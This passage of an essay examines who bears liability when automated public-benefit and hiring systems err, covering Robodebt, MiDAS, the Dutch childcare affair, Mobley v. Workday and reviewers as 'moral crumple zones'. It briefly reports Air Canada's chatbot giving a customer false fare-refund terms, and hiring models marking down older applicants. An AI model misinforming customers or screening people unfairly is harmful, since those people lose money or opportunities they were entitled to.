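The state settled for US$20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The state had already begun refunding US$20.8 million. Of the 8,205 people eligible for the settlement, 3,206 filed claims. After lawyers' fees and other costs, about US$13.2 million was left for them (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*), an average of roughly US$4,100 each. The lawyers said that everyone would get more than the state had seized from them. But Carr reports that some people lost homes or went bankrupt,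 and for them the amount seized is a poor measure of the damage.

#### Suing officials and contractors

In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and others instead sued nineteen members of the agency's staff and three contractors in federal court. The court dismissed the software company SAS in 2020, holding that neither SAS nor its software had contributed to the injuries, according to BSP (2020), the law firm that defended it. The court also refused to let the case continue on behalf of everyone affected, and gradually dropped all but two of the staff members from the case.

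Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had directed the agency, and Stephen Geskey, who had run its policy group, relied on qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the case continue because the law plainly forbids cutting off benefits without a hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that the agency had pursued the four remaining plaintiffs over old benefits, not cut off benefits they were still receiving, and that it had first sent notices and offered an appeal. No earlier case made clear that notices like these were inadequate, so the court granted immunity, two to one.

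The majority said it made no sense to let MiDAS make fraud findings that depend on what a person intended. But it found no evidence connecting the two officials to how the notices were delivered, and the lower court had not held them responsible for the automatic findings. The majority added that the result would have been the same if staff had handled every step. Judge Batchelder, dissenting, described the two officials as the masters of the whole program and would have let a jury decide.

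The two remaining contractors, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, twice failed to have the claims against them dismissed without a trial. The second attempt failed in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The four plaintiffs then settled the case for US$180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won. No court decided whether the companies that supplied MiDAS were liable for what it did.

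Moffett-Massey had meanwhile moved to "special projects", and in the same month Michigan's governor signed a law against fraud findings that no human has verified (Associated Press, 2017). The investigators' 44 percent figure is a reason not to expect too much from the law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. An official asked for contracts and receipts, stopped the payments if something was missing, and demanded money back. In the terms of review by exception, these were referred cases. A person decided each one, and the model did not settle any claim.

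The harm started once an official looked at a parent's case. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the office read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received 9,000 euros in benefit and should have paid 3,000 euros herself, but could prove only 2,800, might have to repay the full 9,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, she could not get an affordable payment plan. Families who had made a small mistake, or none, ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

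One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which made people without it more likely to be referred to an official. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the finance ministry 2.75 million euros. In the earlier visa example, scrutiny was unequal but officers were assumed to treat everyone alike. Here the officials applied a ruinous rule, so each extra referral was far more harmful to the family.

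Human decisions contributed to the affair alongside the model. In the best-known group of cases, officials chose to investigate some 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency. People also adopted the strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Australian tribunals had rejected the faulty method, though the department kept using it, whereas Dutch judges usually agreed with the tax authority when parents appealed. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, two news organisations and a few members of parliament eventually exposed the practice.

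A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors decided in the same month as the resignation not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The state has paid recognised victims at least 30,000 euros each, and more where their losses were larger.

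### Who paid

In all three countries, the people affected bore the losses first, often for years, and some lost their homes. Taxpayers paid after that. The Dutch fine only moved money from one part of the state to another. Officials paid nothing towards compensation, and suppliers contributed only US$180,000 to these settlements, in Michigan, which was less than one percent of what the state paid in its own settlement.

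It is reasonable for the state to pay, because people who suffer a loss need a defendant who can compensate them, and no individual official could have repaid A$751 million. But the agency's managers feel little of the cost, which arrives years later and usually comes from a different budget. The expected savings from Robodebt and revenue from Michigan's system counted in favor of approving them, while later governments had to pay the compensation.

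The suppliers' small share is harder to judge. Michigan's agency wrote many of the rules and forms itself, so a contractor could plausibly say it had built what the customer ordered. SAS made a stronger argument, which a court accepted. But a case that settles before trial leaves the question undecided, and newer laws give suppliers duties that did not exist in 2013.

### Lessons about the software and about the arrangement

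Automation allowed these mistakes to affect many more people. Officials sometimes averaged people's incomes by hand before Robodebt, but doing so for 400,000 people would have required a large staff, some of whom would probably have objected.

The other technical lesson is that people can find a fault in a fixed rule by reading the rule, but this may not carry over to current systems. Anyone who saw the averaging rule could find its fault in a few minutes with an example like the one above. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. A current AI model could read a payslip, see that the job ended in December and avoid this error. Its own errors would be harder to find by reading its instructions, so a deployer would depend more on random audits.

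Most of what went wrong came from the agencies' rules and procedures rather than the kind of software they used. Agencies in Australia and Michigan treated people who did not reply as owing money or having committed fraud. Michigan took Bauserman's tax refund before it had dealt with his protest. Australia's department learned from tribunals that its method was wrong but corrected only the cases it lost. The Dutch office combined a risk score with a penalty unrelated to the mistake. A more accurate model would have hurt fewer people, but the agencies would have treated those it got wrong in the same way.

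### Whether anyone was responsible

Institutions were held responsible when these systems failed, although people often say that automation leaves nobody responsible. Australia and Michigan paid when people sued, the Dutch state set up a compensation scheme, and no court accepted that a computer's part in the decision excused the agency. Inquiries could also name the people who had designed, approved or defended the systems.

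The claim is closer to the truth for individuals. After hundreds of thousands of false debts and tens of thousands of false fraud findings, no official went to prison or paid damages. But this is hard to attribute to automation, because in the Dutch affair officials made the decisions themselves, case by case, and prosecutors still brought no charges. Old legal rules protected individuals: immunity for officials, the standard of proof in criminal trials, and a definition of corruption that requires deceit rather than carelessness.

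Automation did make it harder to identify who was responsible for a decision. When an official decides that a claimant committed fraud, at least one person has judged that claimant. In Michigan, one team drafted the questionnaires, a director led the modernisation, contractors helped to build the software, and other managers arrived around or after the launch. Each did only part of the work, and the court in *Cahoo* looked for evidence linking particular officials to particular faults. An agency can reduce this problem by recording who approved each rule, what legal advice they had, and what error rate they accepted, much as Finland records who is responsible for a procedure in its formal adoption decisions.

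The "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004 is narrower than the popular claim. It concerns machines that learn, whose makers cannot predict what they will do. Robodebt and MiDAS are a poor test of his argument, because people wrote their rules and could have checked them. A manager using a current model could more honestly say that nobody foresaw a particular error, but would still have chosen to let the model's outcomes take effect and whether to audit them.

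## Dividing liability between deployer, supplier and reviewer

The companies that supplied MiDAS settled with the people who sued them, so no court decided whether they were liable. Courts and legislatures have since come closer to an answer, but their rules differ a good deal and are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies for a job as a payroll manager. The employer uses screening software that scores each application out of 100 with a supplier's model. The employer has set the software to reject applications that score below 40, send those that score from 40 to 60 to a recruiter, and invite applicants who score above 60 to an interview. The woman scores 34. She receives a rejection email twenty minutes later, and nobody ever opens her application. She could do the job well, but the model has learned from past hiring to mark down people who left university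 long ago.

She has a possible claim because the model puts older people at a disadvantage. If the software had merely misread her CV, the employer would probably owe her nothing, because private employers in the United States can generally reject a good candidate for a poor reason.

### Why the employer answers first

Courts generally treat software as a means by which a company acts. A clear example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and then applied. Air Canada refused because a page the chatbot had linked to ruled out requests after travel.

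Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

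The decision does not bind other courts. The legal academic Steve Hedley, in a message to a discussion list headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees it as a small step from older cases on pre-programmed tools. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Air Canada had offered no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence to a negligence claim, but the decision left that question open.

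Thorough testing helps less against a claim of discrimination. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody intended the result. The rejected applicant does not have to show that the employer was careless or knew what the model had learned. An applicant alleging age discrimination may still lose, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute.

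Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use their reliance on an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's testing for bias, but does not have to. Colorado's new Act has a similar rule.

### When the supplier acts as the employer's agent

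It is less clear whether the applicant can sue the company that built the model. In the leading case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's case continue on that basis. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers cannot avoid liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, she found it plausible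 that Workday's customers had delegated to it their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". Seyfarth notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, had filed a brief supporting this theory.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency and the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving only the disparate impact claims. Like the early ruling in the Cigna case, this ruling did not establish any facts, such as whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its tools discriminate.

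Under the agency theory, a supplier's liability depends on what the employer has handed over to it. If an employer sorts applications by graduation year in a spreadsheet, the company that sells the spreadsheet has done no screening. In the payroll example, by contrast, only the supplier's model screened the applicant. If a court accepted the theory, she could sue the supplier as well as the employer, which would remain liable.

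#### Progress since 2024

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age claims to join the case as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That July it extended the group to applicants whom Workday's HiredScore tools had scored, ranked or screened, despite Workday's objection that it acquired HiredScore later and that the tools used different algorithms. Morgan (2026) reports in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed.

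More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says would take in millions of applicants. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

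- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine agency job by job.
- Each customer switches the tools on and configures them, and different companies built the tools with different data.
- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the tools scored them at all.
- The applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not.

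The last argument is weaker than it looks, because every employer rejects or ignores many applicants, so finding both outcomes in both groups is unsurprising. A useful analysis would compare how often older and younger applicants failed at each kind of employer. Nobody has done this for age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include applicants' ages.

Workday's argument about recruiters would hardly help the supplier in the payroll example, where no recruiter decided anything. The argument about configuration might help, because the supplier could argue that its model only produced the score of 34 and that the employer turned it into a rejection by setting the cut-off at 40. But whatever cut-off the employer chose, older applicants would still have scored lower than equally good younger ones. The two companies were at fault in different ways, and a rule that holds only one of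 them liable gives the other little reason to correct its own fault.

### What European law gives the applicant

If the same thing happened in Germany, the applicant might expect the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to help. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including software a supplier runs in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took every care, and it cannot exclude that liability towards the injured person by contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points to the directive's duties to disclose evidence and to its presumptions. For example, a court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

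None of this is likely to help her, because the directive covers only certain kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. She lost her salary, which is an economic loss, because of discrimination. The directive would be far more useful to a patient who suffered a haemorrhage after software wrongly renewed a blood thinner.

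The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. When the Commission announced the directive, it said that claims over discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment, for example, would become easier to win. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer writes that no successor is planned.

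The applicant still has two other routes. The first is EU equal-treatment law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, though a rejection email contains very few. The second is data protection law. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach, and an automated rejection without a valid exception under Article 22 is a breach. If employer and supplier are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, each is liable to her for the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. After SCHUFA, a supplier whose score largely determines the outcome may have made an automated decision of its own. However, she must prove actual harm, which may be difficult if forty other people also applied for the job.

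### Colorado's division by fault

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's Act on automated decisions directly addresses the supplier's share of liability, but only for discrimination claims under state law. The applicant would bring an ordinary discrimination claim, and the court would use the section to divide responsibility. A federal court order currently suspends enforcement, but it restrains only the attorney general, so it does not obviously affect private lawsuits.

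Either the deployer or the supplier may be liable, and the court divides fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation. The section does not itself make either liable for the other's share, but it leaves in place any existing rule that does.

A supplier is liable only if the system's output materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the system in a way that the supplier "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If the employer had bought a tool for scheduling interviews and used it to reject applicants, the supplier would owe nothing under the section.

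Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe their intended uses narrowly. But a warning in the manual that the score is "for information only" should not be enough if the supplier advertises a different use, because advertised uses count too. Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's website as offering to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Under a test like Colorado's, such a statement could matter more than a disclaimer.

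#### Splitting an award of 100,000 dollars

Suppose a court awards the applicant 100,000 dollars and finds the employer 60 percent at fault and the supplier 40 percent. The supplier had never compared the model's scores for older and younger people. The employer had let the software reject applicants without auditing any of the rejections. (The section has no formula for the percentages, so another court might divide the fault differently.)

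Business contracts often move such losses with an indemnity, a promise by one party to pay what the other owes. A large supplier may require every customer to indemnify it against claims, and a large customer may demand the reverse. Section 6-1-1707 voids either clause if it protects a party from liability for its own acts or omissions that breach Colorado's discrimination laws.

| Situation | Employer pays | Supplier pays | Applicant receives |
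|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clause: the employer covers the supplier | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Valid clause: the supplier covers the employer | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The section makes the clause void | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, but the supplier is bankrupt | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

The differences between the first three rows don't affect the applicant, but they matter a lot to the companies. Suppose testing the model for age bias and correcting it would have cost the supplier 25,000 dollars. If the employer has to cover every claim, the supplier saves money by leaving the model alone. If the supplier must pay 40,000 dollars itself, this one claim is enough to justify the expense, and the same model may be scoring applicants for hundreds of other customers.

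In the last row the applicant bears the loss, assuming existing law makes each company liable only for its own share. Under the GDPR's rule she could have collected the whole amount from the employer, which would then have had to pursue the bankrupt supplier. Dividing liability by fault is fair between the two companies, but it leaves the applicant, who chose neither of them, with the risk that one cannot pay.

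One reasonable objection to making these clauses void is that a small employer cannot examine a supplier's model and may sensibly want to pay more for full protection. Colorado does not let the employer buy protection from the supplier for the employer's own share of fault. But because the court divides liability by fault, that share should be small if the employer used the software as instructed and had no means of finding the problem. The objection is weaker for an employer that could have audited its rejections and chose not to.

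Despite the ban, a supplier that has given its customers the documentation the Act requires can still enforce an indemnity for uses it did not intend. Other contract terms remain valid unless another law forbids them, and both companies may insure themselves. It is unclear whether the ban covers a clause that caps the supplier's liability at, say, one year's fees. The ban probably does not cover a cap on refunds for poor service, but it probably does cover a cap that would make the employer pay most of the supplier's 40,000 dollars, because the section also applies to clauses that have the effect of an indemnity without using the word.

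### The reviewer as a crumple zone

So far nobody has a reason to blame the recruiter, who never saw the application. Suppose the applicant then asks for a human review. The recruiter has 240 files to review in an eight-hour day, or two minutes each. The screen shows the score of 34 but not the factors behind it. The recruiter confirms the rejection, and the employer can now tell a court that a person considered the case.

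The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 paper of that name, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, even though the operator had little control over it.

A common example is a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. An employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it misclassified her for more than four seconds. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the collision. The employee had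 been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Prosecutors charged the employee, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. Uber quickly reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that the company escaped all legal liability.

Another of their examples is closer to review by exception. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners, which flag people for staff to search by hand. Early suspicion fell on the staff. But if the scanners flagged many people who carried nothing, as Chiodo and colleagues suggest, the staff were tired and had reason to stop expecting weapons.

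The driver and perhaps the searchers made mistakes. Elish questions how much of the blame they should bear, but two striking cases cannot show how people usually distribute blame.

#### Experiments on blame

Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested this in 2020 by asking people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The second result fits Elish's account, but the first does not suggest a general tendency to blame the nearest human.

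Jurors may also punish a professional for disagreeing with an AI system. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. In some versions an AI system had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it.

| Condition the radiologist missed | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
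|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | About 50% | About 73% |
| Cancer | About 64% | About 79% |

A radiologist who missed a problem that the AI had also missed fared only slightly better than one who had worked without AI, but disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist's case. Participants were more lenient if they learned that many of the AI's warnings were false alarms.

This is weaker support for the crumple zone than it may seem. The AI's warning was correct in the version where the radiologist was judged more harshly, and ignoring a correct warning may well be worse than missing something without one. Participants also judged only the radiologist and could not assign part of the blame to the hospital or the company that made the AI, so the study cannot show that the radiologist took blame that belonged to others.

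In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors favorably for following AI advice to give standard treatment, but less favorably for giving standard treatment after rejecting AI advice to do something unusual.

Together, the two juror studies suggest that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the machine, at least when its advice is conventional. That is a bad incentive for a recruiter whose job is to find the machine's mistakes. However, none of the experiments concerns hiring, and a recruiter is in less legal danger than a doctor. Most American appeals courts do not hold individual employees personally liable under the federal employment discrimination laws, so a recruiter is more likely to lose a bonus or a job than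 to pay damages.

Chiodo and colleagues identify a difficulty in protecting reviewers. When a person only approves or stops the machine's output, it is easy to identify who approved it, but that person contributed very little. When the person and machine exchange information repeatedly, the person has more influence, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused the mistake. They want courts to consider the arrangement instead of treating the person as the default scapegoat. In the recruiter's case, a court could start with the employer's decision to give the recruiter two minutes and no explanation.

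### Whether a learning system leaves a gap

If the recruiter is not to blame, Andreas Matthias's argument about machines that learn suggests that nobody may be. He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. If neither its makers nor its operators can predict its behaviour, no one meets these conditions. Society then has to either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for some harms.

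The argument fits the payroll example fairly well at first. Nobody at the supplier decided to mark down people who left university long ago, and nobody at the employer knew that the model did so, so the score of 34 may have surprised everyone.

One reply is that responsibility should be traced to the decisions about how to use the system, rather than to the individual rejections. Someone at the employer chose the cut-off of 40, decided that rejections would take effect without a recruiter, and set the number of files a recruiter must handle in a day. Like the benefits manager who accepted a known error rate, that person made ordinary human decisions and can answer for their foreseeable results, however the model works. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the responsibilities people decide to assign, not on the complexity of the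 technology. For example, Finland's adoption decisions specify who is responsible for an automated procedure.

The reply is persuasive for errors that someone expected or could have found. The age pattern is one of these, because comparing scores by age is an obvious test for hiring software. If the supplier gave the employer a false error rate, the supplier bears more of the responsibility. If neither company measured the error rate, each is responsible for going ahead without knowing it.

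But the author of a decision is not always to blame for it. A manager might choose a threshold carefully, audit the results and pay for enough reviewers, and the system might still make an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for an error like that, but the law can still make someone pay compensation. The Product Liability Directive does so for injuries, and liability for disparate impact does not depend on anyone's intentions.

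Some people will want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it, a mismatch John Danaher has called a "retribution gap". An organisation under this pressure may be tempted to blame the reviewer, whose name is on the file.

### What to settle before launch

Much of this is easier to arrange before the software rejects its first applicant than after a lawsuit begins. The contract should describe the intended use exactly as the employer plans it. If the software will reject applicants with no recruiter involved, the contract should state this, so that the supplier cannot later call it an unintended use. It should also specify who chooses the cut-off, who tests for differences between groups and how often, and how much notice the supplier gives before changing the model. The employer needs a right to the logs and to the supplier's help if an applicant sues, because it may have to explain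 a score that it did not calculate.

The supplier might also promise a fixed payment if its system fails, for example to cover the cost of re-examining applications after a faulty update. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, analyses promises of this kind for services that provide human back-up for AI. If the loss is *v* and the customer can prove the failure with probability *θ*, the promised payment must be at least

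*v* / *θ*

to cover the loss on average. Suppose the employer has to re-examine 3,000 applications at 20 dollars each, a loss of 60,000 dollars. If it could prove the supplier's failure three times in four, the promise would have to be for 80,000 dollars. The chance of proof falls if the employer checks the software with a program built on the same underlying model, because both may make the same mistake. At one chance in two, the promise would have to be for 120,000 dollars.

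A court may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that the supplier has promised to pay for a breach. English courts strike down a payment that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, and American courts generally tie it more closely to the actual or expected loss. The employer also cannot recover more than the supplier is able to pay. An employer may do better to keep good logs and check the results independently, so that it has a better chance of proving its claim, than to negotiate a larger sum.

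Bauer points to exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. In his model, these exclusions leave a provider with only its own capital to pay claims. An employer should therefore ask for the wording of the supplier's policy, not just a certificate that one exists. It should also check its own employment practices policy, the usual cover for discrimination claims, for an AI exclusion and for conditions such as a human review of every rejection. The employer would breach such a condition whenever the AI rejected an applicant without human review.

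Colorado requires the supplier as well as the employer to keep records for three years. The employer should also record the score, the cut-off in force that day, and whether anyone opened the application. Much of the argument in *Mobley* is about whether the software scored particular people at all, which could be checked quickly with a log. The employer also needs a lawful way to compare outcomes by age, such as a separate file that recruiters cannot see. Without one, it cannot find a problem like the payroll applicant's, and neither side can prove much in court.

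To protect the reviewer, the file should show how many cases the employer assigned that day, how long it allowed for each, and what information was on the screen. If something goes wrong, investigators can then work through Chiodo and colleagues' categories of failure, examining the AI and the workflow first, then the screen design, before they consider the person. The file should name both the recruiter and the manager who approved the cut-off and the staffing.
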